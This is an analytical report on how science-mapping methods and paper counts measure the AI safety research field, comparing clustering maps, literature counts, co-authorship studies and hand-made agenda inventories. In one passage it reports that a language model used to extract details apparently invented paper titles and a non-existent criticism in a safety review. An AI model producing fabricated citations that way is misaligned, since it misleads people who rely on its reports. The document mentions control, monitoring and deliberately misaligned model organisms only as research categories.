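A clustering algorithm gives each possible grouping a score and searches for the highest one. The version by Waltman and van Eck (2012), in *A new methodology for constructing a publication-level classification system of science*, starts by dividing the strength of each link by the total strength of all the paper's links. Otherwise fields where people cite a lot, such as cell biology, would count for more than fields like mathematics. If cᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between papers i and j, the adjusted strength is

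aᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ.

The algorithm then looks for the grouping that maximises

V = Σ (aᵢⱼ − r),

where the sum runs over all pairs of papers in the same cluster, counted in both directions. The analyst chooses r, the resolution, which lies between 0 and 1. Putting two papers in one cluster adds the strength of their link to the score and subtracts r. A large cluster contains many pairs with weak links or none, so it scores well only if r is low.

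Waltman and van Eck used direct citations alone, but the formula works for any links. Suppose that the four papers have both kinds, and that each shared reference and each direct citation counts as 1. A's link with B then has strength 2 and its link with C strength 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after the adjustment. The scores are:

| Grouping | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 2.80 | 0.40 | −4.40 |
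| A with B, C with D | 2.27 | 1.47 | −0.13 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.93 | 0.13 | −1.47 |
| Each paper alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best map of the same papers and links has one cluster at a resolution of 0.1, two at 0.3 and four at 0.7. The weights also affect the grouping. If a direct citation counted three times as much as a shared reference, the best grouping at 0.3 would put A with C and B with D.

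A field can appear as three clusters or thirty, depending on the settings used to make the map. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) sorted the same 8.2 million papers into three classifications that differed only in the resolution and the minimum size of a research area. None of these settings is correct in itself. A foundation needs a coarse map to choose between interpretability and multi-agent safety, and a fine one to choose between two interpretability methods. Because the number of clusters depends on the settings, it doesn't measure how diverse a field is.

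The minimum cluster size can hide small agendas. Waltman and van Eck dissolve any cluster below the minimum and move its papers to the most closely related cluster that is large enough. Murdick and Klavans require at least 25 papers in five years. An agenda with eight researchers might not have that many papers in the database.

Finding the best grouping of millions of papers is usually infeasible. The algorithm therefore starts from partly random choices, and different runs produce somewhat different maps. Waltman and van Eck suggest running it several times and keeping the highest-scoring result.

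### One set of papers, eight maps

For a journal issue titled "Same Data, Different Results", several teams used their own methods to map the same 111,616 astronomy papers from 2003 to 2010. *Comparison of topic extraction approaches and their results* (Velden, Boyack and colleagues, 2017) compares eight of the maps, which had between 11 and 555 topics. One team had produced versions with 22, 42, 115 and 434 clusters at different resolutions.

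Velden and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two maps group the papers identically and 0 means a paper's cluster on one map gives no information about its cluster on the other. They left out one map because its clusters overlapped. The median score between pairs of the other seven maps was 0.36. The highest score, 0.63, was between two maps that used direct citation with different algorithms. Three maps that used the same algorithm with different links scored only 0.31 to 0.36 with one another. The choice of links therefore seems to affect the map more than the choice of algorithm, though this is tentative because the maps also differed in their number of clusters.

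All eight maps kept some groups of papers together, and the 13 largest of these groups contained 23,217 papers, about a fifth of the total. Some of the differences between the maps were harmless. For example, most maps put dark energy and the rapid expansion of the early universe in one topic, while two separated them. Either choice is defensible because the two phenomena are distinct but may be related.

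Other differences could mislead a funder. The direct-citation maps left out about 9% of the papers because no chain of citations connected them to the main network. On two maps that also used words, a large share of these papers fell into a single topic, apparently space missions. A funder with only a direct-citation map might have concluded that few astronomers worked on that topic. Words can also mislead. A map that combined them with shared references seems to have put papers about other sources of radiation in solar physics because they mentioned plasma.

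One team located the astronomy papers on a map of all science. Maps of astronomy alone showed a few coherent clusters at the edges of the field, but the map of all science showed many small topics there, some with clear links to geology or climate science. A map of alignment papers alone has the same weakness, and would leave out work on multi-agent safety that economists do under another name.

Different algorithms can produce different clusters from the same links. *Clustering scientific publications based on citation relations* (2015) applied two algorithms to the same citations among papers in library and information science. One produced two clusters about bibliometric networks, and the other produced one.

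*A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) describes two schools of thought about such differences. Some researchers try to establish which map is most accurate, while others consider several maps equally valid. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, defend tests of accuracy. One such test measures how well a map keeps together papers that acknowledge the same grant, since these are probably about the same topic. The test is sensible, although a broad grant can fund unrelated papers.

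Held, Laudel and Gläser (2021) ran a harder test in *Challenges to the validity of topic reconstruction*. They first worked out what the topics were in part of physics, then tried to recover them with direct citation and bibliographic coupling, using two algorithms for each. None of the four combinations recovered all the small topics at any one resolution, and none recovered the medium-sized topics at all. Held and colleagues concluded that analysts need several combinations to find most topics. A funder should therefore put very little trust in a gap that appears on only one map, and more in one that appears on several.

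### Labels and indicators

Waltman and van Eck label clusters by extracting noun phrases from titles and abstracts and scoring how relevant each phrase is to its cluster. They give every cluster several phrases because one is rarely enough to describe it. A label may still fit only some of the cluster's papers, so anyone who plans to act on it should read a sample of them first.

Analysts can then filter clusters by size and growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University does this in *Red-hot topics in AI research*, using its public Map of Science. Of nearly 86,000 clusters, only 39 had at least 2,000 new articles in five years and a higher share of recent articles than 90% of clusters. Of these, 21 were about AI. This works well for finding busy areas, but it would exclude almost any neglected line of research.

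To see where countries concentrate their work, Murdick and Klavans compare the number of papers each country has in a cluster with the number expected from its share of world research. A country that produces 15% of the world's papers should have about 30 in a cluster of 200. If it has 60, its ratio is 2. On their 2018 map, China had 4.4 times as many papers on lithium-ion batteries as the United States. The United States was clearly above its expected number in 13 of the 101 clusters, all of them on measurement, modelling or device engineering rather than making the bulk materials. The same comparison for companies and foundations could show whether they all favour the same alignment agendas.

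### Using a map to move money

Murdick and Klavans also try to predict which clusters will attract citations. Their statistical model uses 28 features, drawn from measures such as publication growth and citations between clusters. It explains 67% of the variation in later citations per paper for the 2018 map and 73% for the 2021 map. The 2021 equations explained 60% when applied to the 2018 map. This suggests that the pattern is fairly stable, but applying later equations to an earlier map does not test a forecast.

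They use the predictions to rank ten countries and regions by how quickly their research moves towards the 10,000 clusters with the highest predicted citations. For example, a country scores 13.8 points if its number of papers in those clusters grows by 17% a year and its total number of papers grows by 3.2%. In the 2024 ranking, India came first, China fourth, the European Union seventh and the United States eighth.

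Murdick and Klavans argue that such rankings can prompt a funder to review its priorities, question spending in areas with weak or declining signals, and ask whether a slow shift is deliberate. They reject using the rankings mechanically to allocate funds. They also suggest that a US official who saw from the more detailed maps how little American work there was on core battery chemistry could ask whether calls for proposals were failing to attract it, or whether it was too late to compete.

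They acknowledge that Chinese institutions strongly reward citations, which may inflate China's position, and that another database, algorithm or threshold could change the order. They have not yet done the full range of robustness tests. Klavans works for the company that maintains the clustering and prediction system. All ten countries and regions grew faster in the top clusters than their own average, probably in part because the model selects its features from measures that include past growth.

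For alignment, the maps seem more useful than the ranking. A funder who moved money towards research with high predicted citations would mostly support agendas that were already doing well, and if several funders did this, herding would increase. These funders would also look "agile" when they abandoned a neglected agenda.

### What a blank area means

Maps show fairly well how large an area is, who works in it and how isolated it is. Isolation can point to redundancy, since two clusters with similar labels that hardly cite each other may be two communities doing the same work without knowing it. Growth is harder to interpret because clusters split. A 2018 cluster on image editing with generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image-generating AI, had split into four by 2021, including one on video compression and one on biometric security. An analyst who followed only the original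 topic might have reported a decline.

Citations are a poor measure of quality because some are a formality and others are criticism. A map also can't distinguish a missed opportunity from a dead end. For example, a map of ulcer research from 1970 would have made the bacterial theory look much like ideas that deserved to be dropped. Vonortas and Ràfols (2018), in *The Use of Research Portfolios in Science Policy*, recommend portfolio maps as an aid to discussion. On that view, an empty area on an alignment map is a reason to ask specialists why it is empty.

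The specialists may know of work that has never appeared in a paper. AI companies keep some research private for commercial or security reasons. Researchers also seldom write up failures, so an area can look untouched even though several teams have tried it and given up.

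## What maps of the safety literature have found

Researchers who map the AI safety literature to find gaps must first decide which papers count as safety research. At least seven teams have done this since 2022, and their totals range from 200 papers to about 55,000. Most agree that the field has grown quickly, but they need not count the same papers, and that choice affects both the growth rate and whether the field has grown faster than AI research as a whole.

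### How many papers there are

An early count came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for work on interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, and reward learning with models that learn their objective from people instead of receiving a fixed one. Toner and Acharya searched CSET's map of science, which groups papers by citations, and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then read a sample of abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

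The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all clusters that were mainly about AI. Toner and Acharya inferred that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with stickers on it that a model mistakes for a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya suspected that the topic's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems.

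Reward learning is the weakest part of the count. Much of that work was about making robots easier to teach, and Toner and Acharya call some of it a borderline case. They give the relevant share of one cluster of 1,352 papers as an estimated 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix. They also left out a cluster of 1,268 papers because it wasn't mainly technical, although it included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into a list of research problems. The count therefore includes thousands of papers on robots but omits some of the best-known work on AI safety. It also predates ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

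ETO, the Georgetown observatory that maintains the public version of the map, classifies articles one at a time. As ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains, staff at CSET labelled articles using a written definition. The team then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, that predicted whether an article was relevant, and used the rules to train a classifier for all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO has published three editions of the results, starting with ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* in 2024. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* followed in 2025, and the page ETO's *AI safety* has the latest data:

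| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 55,000 |
| With American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Most-cited tenth, American authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Most-cited tenth, Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The last total is an estimate from the country figures. For example, 11,829 articles with American authors are 21% of the total.

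Most of the apparent halving of the American share in two years is probably not real. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The next edition has only 11,829, even though it covers 2019–2024, a period of the same length in which American output grew by 66%. The underlying data must therefore have changed, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on authors' affiliations. Comparisons within one edition are safer. In the latest, Chinese output grew by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%, from a very low base. American articles have 48 citations on average, Chinese ones 36 and Indian ones 13.

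In its first two editions, ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research. The latest share is probably a little under 3%, judging by ETO's remark that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. These figures are too rough to show that the share has risen.

ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability and the testing of deployed systems. But the definition excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, so much agent foundations work would probably fall outside it. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, an engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which would surprise most people who work on alignment.

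*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) is narrower but more detailed. It used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

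By this count there were only nine safety papers in 2019, yet Toner and Acharya found thousands of papers on adversarial examples. The counts probably differ because the model had to put each paper in one class, and the safety class, "frontier & misalignment", was separate from those for reliability, explainability and fairness. A 2019 paper on fooling an image classifier would probably not count as safety, but a 2025 paper on fooling a chatbot probably would. If so, part of the 25-fold rise happened because researchers began studying old topics in language models.

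### What the papers are about

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also sorts the safety papers into 17 subfields. Interpretability is the largest with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its flaws. There are 45 papers on multi-agent safety and 27 on agent foundations. Interpretability has about 24 times as many papers as agent foundations, a higher ratio than the fifteen to one in the 2025 list of researchers.

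Conference papers probably exaggerate the difference. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) notes that researchers communicate a substantial part of their work on the Alignment Forum, a curated website. Agent foundations work fits better there than at a machine learning conference. The classification can also create apparent gaps, because it assigns each paper to just one subfield. Only nine papers are classified under control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, but another 53 are on monitoring, one of the main tools of control.

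The most useful result for a funder may be that most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would leave out. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the authors track. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The authors estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the change.

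Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked whether safety research is mainly about existential risk, as much public debate assumes. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers with a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from eleven influential works. This gave them 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after screening and reading. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on agents that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk.

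Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than existential risk and continues an older tradition of safety engineering. The first part is clearly right, since the papers exist. But the proportion of papers on each topic means little, because "robust" is the standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate noise and outliers, and the search was bound to find many papers on them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

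In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research at companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Some of the company papers came from an earlier count by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. Safety made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment or testing and evaluation, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

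Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to risks that appear once a product is in use. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. For example, companies had 9 papers on medical uses and universities had 53. Companies had 6 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and universities had 16, but none of these covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

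These percentages depend heavily on the search terms. The published list of medical terms includes "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient" or "doctor". The search can also find papers unrelated to risk, and only 26% of the medical matches were safety papers. The eleven institutions account for only a small part of AI research in medicine, where ETO counts 200,000 articles, although most of those probably apply AI to medical problems without studying the risks. The evidence for a gap in research on persuasion and flattery is stronger. The search found 22 such papers among about 5,100, so even if it missed three out of four, there would be only about 88.

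It is harder to tell whether companies neglect these risks, because they have the records of how people use their products and, as Strauss and colleagues argue, have commercial reasons not to publish what they find.

Their citation figures also depend heavily on which papers are included. In their data, OpenAI's generative AI papers have 17,709 citations in total, but the data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which alone has about 13,000.

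### How the definition sets the total

Two other teams studied who works with whom, and also had to choose their papers first. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those on safety or ethics. In 2026 a group of social science PhD students published a network based on 200 papers that they had picked by hand. The seven totals are:

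| Count | Sources searched | What qualifies | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, latest edition | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Making AI work as intended with few side effects, including bias and explainability | about 55,000 |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters, up to about 2021 | Clusters on robustness, interpretability or reward learning | 15,197 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety or ethics as the main topic | 6,442 |
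| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety of frontier AI, and misalignment | 2,328 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, 2020–2025 | Safety and reliability before or after release | 1,178 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases, up to 2023 | A stated need for safe AI, and lessons beyond one application | 383 |
| PhD students' network | Reading lists, forums and searches, 2015–2025 | Works that people in the field treat as essential | 200 |

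The counts vary partly because they draw on different sources, but definitions matter a great deal even when the sources overlap. Roytburg and Miller found 1,038 papers on safety or ethics at NeurIPS alone between 2020 and 2024. For the same years, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports 576 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined. Even if half of Roytburg and Miller's papers were about ethics, the remaining 519 from one conference would nearly equal the other paper's total for three.

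Advocates can therefore cite "less than 1%" of AI research to show that safety is neglected, or 8.3% of conference papers to show that it is thriving. Neither figure is wrong, but a funder can learn little about alignment from either. Much of the research ETO counts would exist even if nobody worried about losing control of AI, because companies need products that work. A funder will learn more by comparing areas within one count than by comparing totals across counts, and should check whether the result holds under a different definition.

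### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure the divide between AI safety, which they associate with advanced systems and catastrophic risks, and AI ethics, which they associate with present harms such as discrimination. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. They then scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics and 609 mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

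Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community. If two groups of similar size collaborated at random, the figure would be about 50%. Roytburg and Miller take this as evidence of a "schism" and argue that repairing it requires shared benchmarks and conferences.

The figure probably overstates the divide, because the papers that connect authors also determine the authors' labels. When two people write a safety paper together, it pushes both of their scores towards safety. An author with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore involve an author with a mixed record. Such authors make up 51% of the network, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned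 each of them to one side. They checked whether the result was due to chance by shuffling the authors' labels and measuring again. But shuffling also removes the connection between the labels and the joint papers, so this test cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from the scoring.

Their other results suggest a milder separation. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers but only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher.

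Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the two communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, so a few prolific authors are enough to produce most of this concentration, wherever one draws the line between communities.

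The PhD students' network looks far more connected. It has 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group. Universities are at its centre. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions that published the most papers, but they collaborated less with outsiders. The people who link different parts of the network often moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

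The students asked readers to check their list of papers, and several objected to it. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole list. This reader estimated that including the papers listed on such programmes' websites would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellowship mentors often come from universities and companies, so universities may look central partly because of how authors state their affiliations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts a fellowship as the host even if only the acknowledgments mention it, and there MATS ranks first with 48 papers.

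Another reader thought that citations would give a wider and less selective sample, since about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it, that they had avoided keywords because these might give a distorted picture of an interdisciplinary field, and that they planned to compare their results with a larger set. That comparison is needed because a list of essential works contains many papers by famous people at large institutions, who tend to have many co-authors, so the method may have made the field look more connected than it is.

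### From a divide to a gap

Even a perfectly measured divide in co-authorship would not prove a gap in knowledge. Co-authorship shows only who wrote papers together, and researchers also learn by reading one another's papers, using one another's software and changing jobs. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, but noted that experts constantly move between the two. Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, which need not mean a lack of intellectual exchange.

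Nobody fully understands how large models reach their answers. Ethics researchers study this problem as transparency, and safety researchers study it as interpretability. If the two groups never write papers together, that alone doesn't show whether there is a gap in the research, because at least three things could be true. Ethics researchers may be using interpretability tools they read about, in which case there is no gap. Both groups may be inventing the same tools, which would be redundant. Or neither group may have asked whether the tools can detect discrimination in, for example, a hiring system, which would be a gap.

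To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the groups cite each other's methods, compare the methods for duplication, and list the questions that neither field studies. Citations would be a good start, although Roytburg and Miller avoided them because a citation can mean many things. Zollman's model suggests that some separation may be useful. Joint conferences are cheap enough to be worth trying anyway, but the 83.1% figure is weak evidence that a funder should pay for more joint papers.

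### Whether anyone checks the results

These counts don't measure whether the findings are correct, so ten unchecked interpretability papers take up as much space on a map as ten that other teams have confirmed. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment needs stricter standards of evidence than most AI research, because a safety claim is a claim that something will not happen, and a rare failure could be catastrophic. To see how far the field falls short of these standards, Navaie registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers and has reported a pilot with ten.

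Navaie checked each of the ten papers for five practices. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One met the standard for transparency, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

The pilot covered only ten papers, so its results are very uncertain. It found none with independent verification, but the 95% confidence interval for the share that have it runs from 0% to 27.8%. A random sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time if a quarter of all alignment papers had independent verification, and about 11% of the time if a fifth did. If the full study examined 30 papers and again found none, the upper limit would fall to about 11%. The pilot also included only two papers on mechanistic interpretability and one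 on robustness, so it provides almost no evidence about differences between agendas.

Navaie thinks the pilot is enough to establish that independent verification isn't common. That is probably true, but the interval accounts only for sampling error. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, though the full study will use a second coder. More importantly, the measure depends on what a paper cites. If another team replicates a result a year later, the original paper cannot mention it, so the measure would record no verification even in a field where replication was routine. A better test would be to pick older papers and search for later attempts to reproduce them. It is still reasonable to suspect that verification is uncommon, because the priority rule rewards replication so little.

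### Counting papers when AI helps to write them

All the trends so far rest on the assumption that a paper represents roughly the same amount of research from year to year, and that assumption is failing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers post much of their work, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling took about eight years. Boboris attributes part of the recent rise to AI tools, which make some research tasks faster and easier. The number of researchers hasn't doubled in two years, so papers per researcher must have gone up.

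Some of the extra papers report real findings sooner, while others add very little, and a count does not distinguish them. Using shares instead of totals helps only if AI speeds up every area equally, and it doesn't seem to. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold while total submissions doubled. The same could happen within alignment. Suppose two agendas each produce 100 papers a year. One relies on automated experiments on models, and AI tools triple its output. The other relies on proving theorems, and its output rises by a fifth. The first agenda's share goes from 50% to 71% even though no researchers have switched agendas, and a funder might wrongly conclude that they were abandoning theory. The shares could also shift toward theory, since AI systems have recently become very good at proofs.

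On October 1, 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two new papers a month while it improves its moderation. The limit will distort publication trends. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so a research blogger, telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns, which a researcher working alone cannot do. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, according to Avasthi. Some neglected agendas rely on independent researchers and very small groups, who could therefore seem to publish less when they have only moved their papers to a forum or combined two short ones.

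The author cap has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October. One month is too short to judge the effect, and who submits may have changed a lot even though the total has not fallen.

An earlier rule applies only to review articles and position papers in computer science, which must now be peer reviewed before arXiv will accept them, The Decoder reports. Conceptual work on alignment often takes the form of a position paper, so an analyst who relies on arXiv may see it decline for reasons unrelated to interest in the subject.

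Most published maps avoid the worst of this. ETO's data end in 2024, before most of the recent surge, and the arXiv limit does not apply to conferences. But conference counts can still be inflated, because the number of accepted papers rises with the number of submissions. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, while their acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%. For any trend that runs past 2024, an analyst should also count distinct authors, whose number is harder to inflate than the number of papers, and treat October 2026 as a break in the arXiv series.

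## Inventories of agendas, people and money

Counts of papers leave out most forum posts and unpublished work, and don't show how many people work on an agenda or who pays them. Some researchers therefore compile inventories by hand. The most detailed one for alignment is probably the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual list of agendas with publications, researchers and criticisms for each. The first edition appeared in 2023, and Arb Research, a consultancy, produced the third at the end of 2025. The review covers technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and omits policy and misuse.

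### Making a list by hand

*Methodology* describes how the 2025 edition was compiled. The compilers collected about 3,300 links from the year to November 30, 2025, including arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum. A language model removed links that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The compilers found that it systematically missed things, so they went through the remaining links themselves and reclassified them. They kept about 800, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. They attribute the increase partly to a more thorough search, so it is a poor measure of how fast the field is growing.

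The compilers began with the previous year's list of agendas and split or merged entries, ending with about 70. They also asked AI tools to derive categories from the papers and tried automated clustering, but rejected the results as not very good. Their categories depend on their own judgement rather than on a resolution setting, as a computed map does, and another team might divide the same papers differently. In 2024 the main division was between understanding AI systems and controlling them. In 2025 it was between "black-box" work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" work, which looks inside the model. A funder who compares the two editions could mistake some of this reorganisation for a change in research.

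The review is "shallow" because the compilers aren't specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each of the 70, or about ten minutes for each of the 800 links. They asked ten friends in AI safety to read a draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Readers found omissions in earlier editions. The 2024 edition at first left out an agenda on the brain's social instincts that the 2023 edition had included, and the compilers restored it after its researcher noticed. Small agendas are especially easy to overlook because they may depend on one or two people.

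The compilers also admit a bias towards legible work, meaning research whose aims and results outsiders can easily recognise and judge. They tried to include early and obscure ideas, but say they mostly captured problems that someone can already write a paper on. Many neglected bets are hard to explain at first, so an agenda's absence from the list is weak evidence that nobody is pursuing it.

The entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for good but overlooked alignment ideas, had a more embarrassing problem. A reader from the company reported that the entry's three outputs had correct links but invented titles. A criticism listed in the same entry didn't seem to exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had caused the errors, which is plausible because the compilers used one to extract details such as titles. The compilers say they gave it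 one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but some errors evidently got through.

One bad entry doesn't show that the other 70 are unreliable. A simple check would be to draw 100 links at random and compare each title with the page it leads to. If all 100 matched, the error rate would very probably be below 3%.

The compilers disclose that Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, paid for the 2025 edition. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the groups that such a review describes. Nothing suggests that it influenced the entries, and a list of agendas leaves less room for bias than a ranking would. But a funder that wants to find its own blind spots should probably also pay for an inventory by people who don't share its view of the field.

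### Outputs are not effort

The number of outputs varies widely between agendas. The 2025 edition lists 57 under red-teaming and 44 under sparse coding, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can name. It lists 22 under control, 10 under agent foundations and 2 under "Scientist AI", a plan for powerful models that make predictions but don't act as agents.

These numbers are a poor guide to how effort is divided, as the entry on iterative alignment shows. Iterative alignment is the everyday work of adjusting a model by rewarding better answers, and teams at most large AI companies do it. The compilers estimate that it occupies more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", but they list only 18 outputs. Sparse coding has more than twice as many outputs and almost certainly far fewer people. Academics and fellowship participants need papers, while the main output of company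 teams improving a product is usually a better model. The size of the field also depends heavily on what is counted as part of it, since the 2025 list of safety organisations has only about 600 technical FTEs for all agendas combined.

An inventory can also list a team's outputs under its old agenda after the team has changed direction. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent the year shifting from ambitious reverse engineering to using whatever tools help with concrete safety problems. The review lists three outputs under pragmatic interpretability, so a funder might think the agenda is tiny, even though one of the best-known teams in the field had just adopted it. The team announced the change on December 1, a day after the review's coverage ended.

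Comparisons between agendas also depend on category boundaries. The 14 entries under white-box safety have 202 outputs, about 20 times as many as agent foundations. This is close to the ratios of 15 to one among researchers and 24 to one among conference papers. But agent foundations is one of nine entries under theory, which together have 65 outputs, so the ratio of white-box safety to theory as a whole is only about three to one. Some papers also appear under several agendas, so the totals count them more than once.

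For assessing a portfolio, the review's counts may be less useful than its guesses about which problems, from a published list of alignment problems, each agenda would help to solve, and how optimistic the agenda's researchers are about the difficulty of alignment. If nearly all the well-staffed agendas assumed that alignment was fairly easy, they might all fail for the same reason. The guesses come from non-specialists, so researchers who work on each agenda, and preferably some of their critics, should check them first.

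### A gap that someone tried to predict

An inventory can help a funder more if it also indicates which gaps others will fill. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to work this out for AI companies in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, as well as arXiv for papers with certain words in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the single category that fitted best.

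Of these papers, 31 (39%) were about improving human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability. Only one was on model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved to study them. Two were on safety by design, which aims for systems that are safe by construction, for example because of a formal proof. None were on multi-agent safety or control.

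A September 2024 correction fixed an error in the code that had wrongly excluded some papers from an earlier version. The text seems not to have been fully updated, since it attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic although the corrected total is 19.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the count on the forum LessWrong and called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the count had missed about half of the company's mechanistic interpretability output. He named three missing papers and two more that would qualify under a broader definition. One of the authors replied that most of them had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website, and declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently. Conmy also noted that the count included informal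 updates from Anthropic but not comparable posts from Google DeepMind. The author explained that Anthropic called its updates papers on its website.

These omissions hardly affect the large categories. With all five papers added, interpretability would rise from 24% to 28% of the total and human feedback would still lead. The empty categories are less certain. If the search missed half of all papers at random, a category with three papers would look empty one time in eight. The misses probably weren't random, because a paper on interacting agents may well not mention safety in its title. Delaney and colleagues note that DeepMind had published general research on multi-agent interactions, which they left out because it wasn't specifically about safety. The zero for multi-agent safety therefore shows that the companies published very little under that name.

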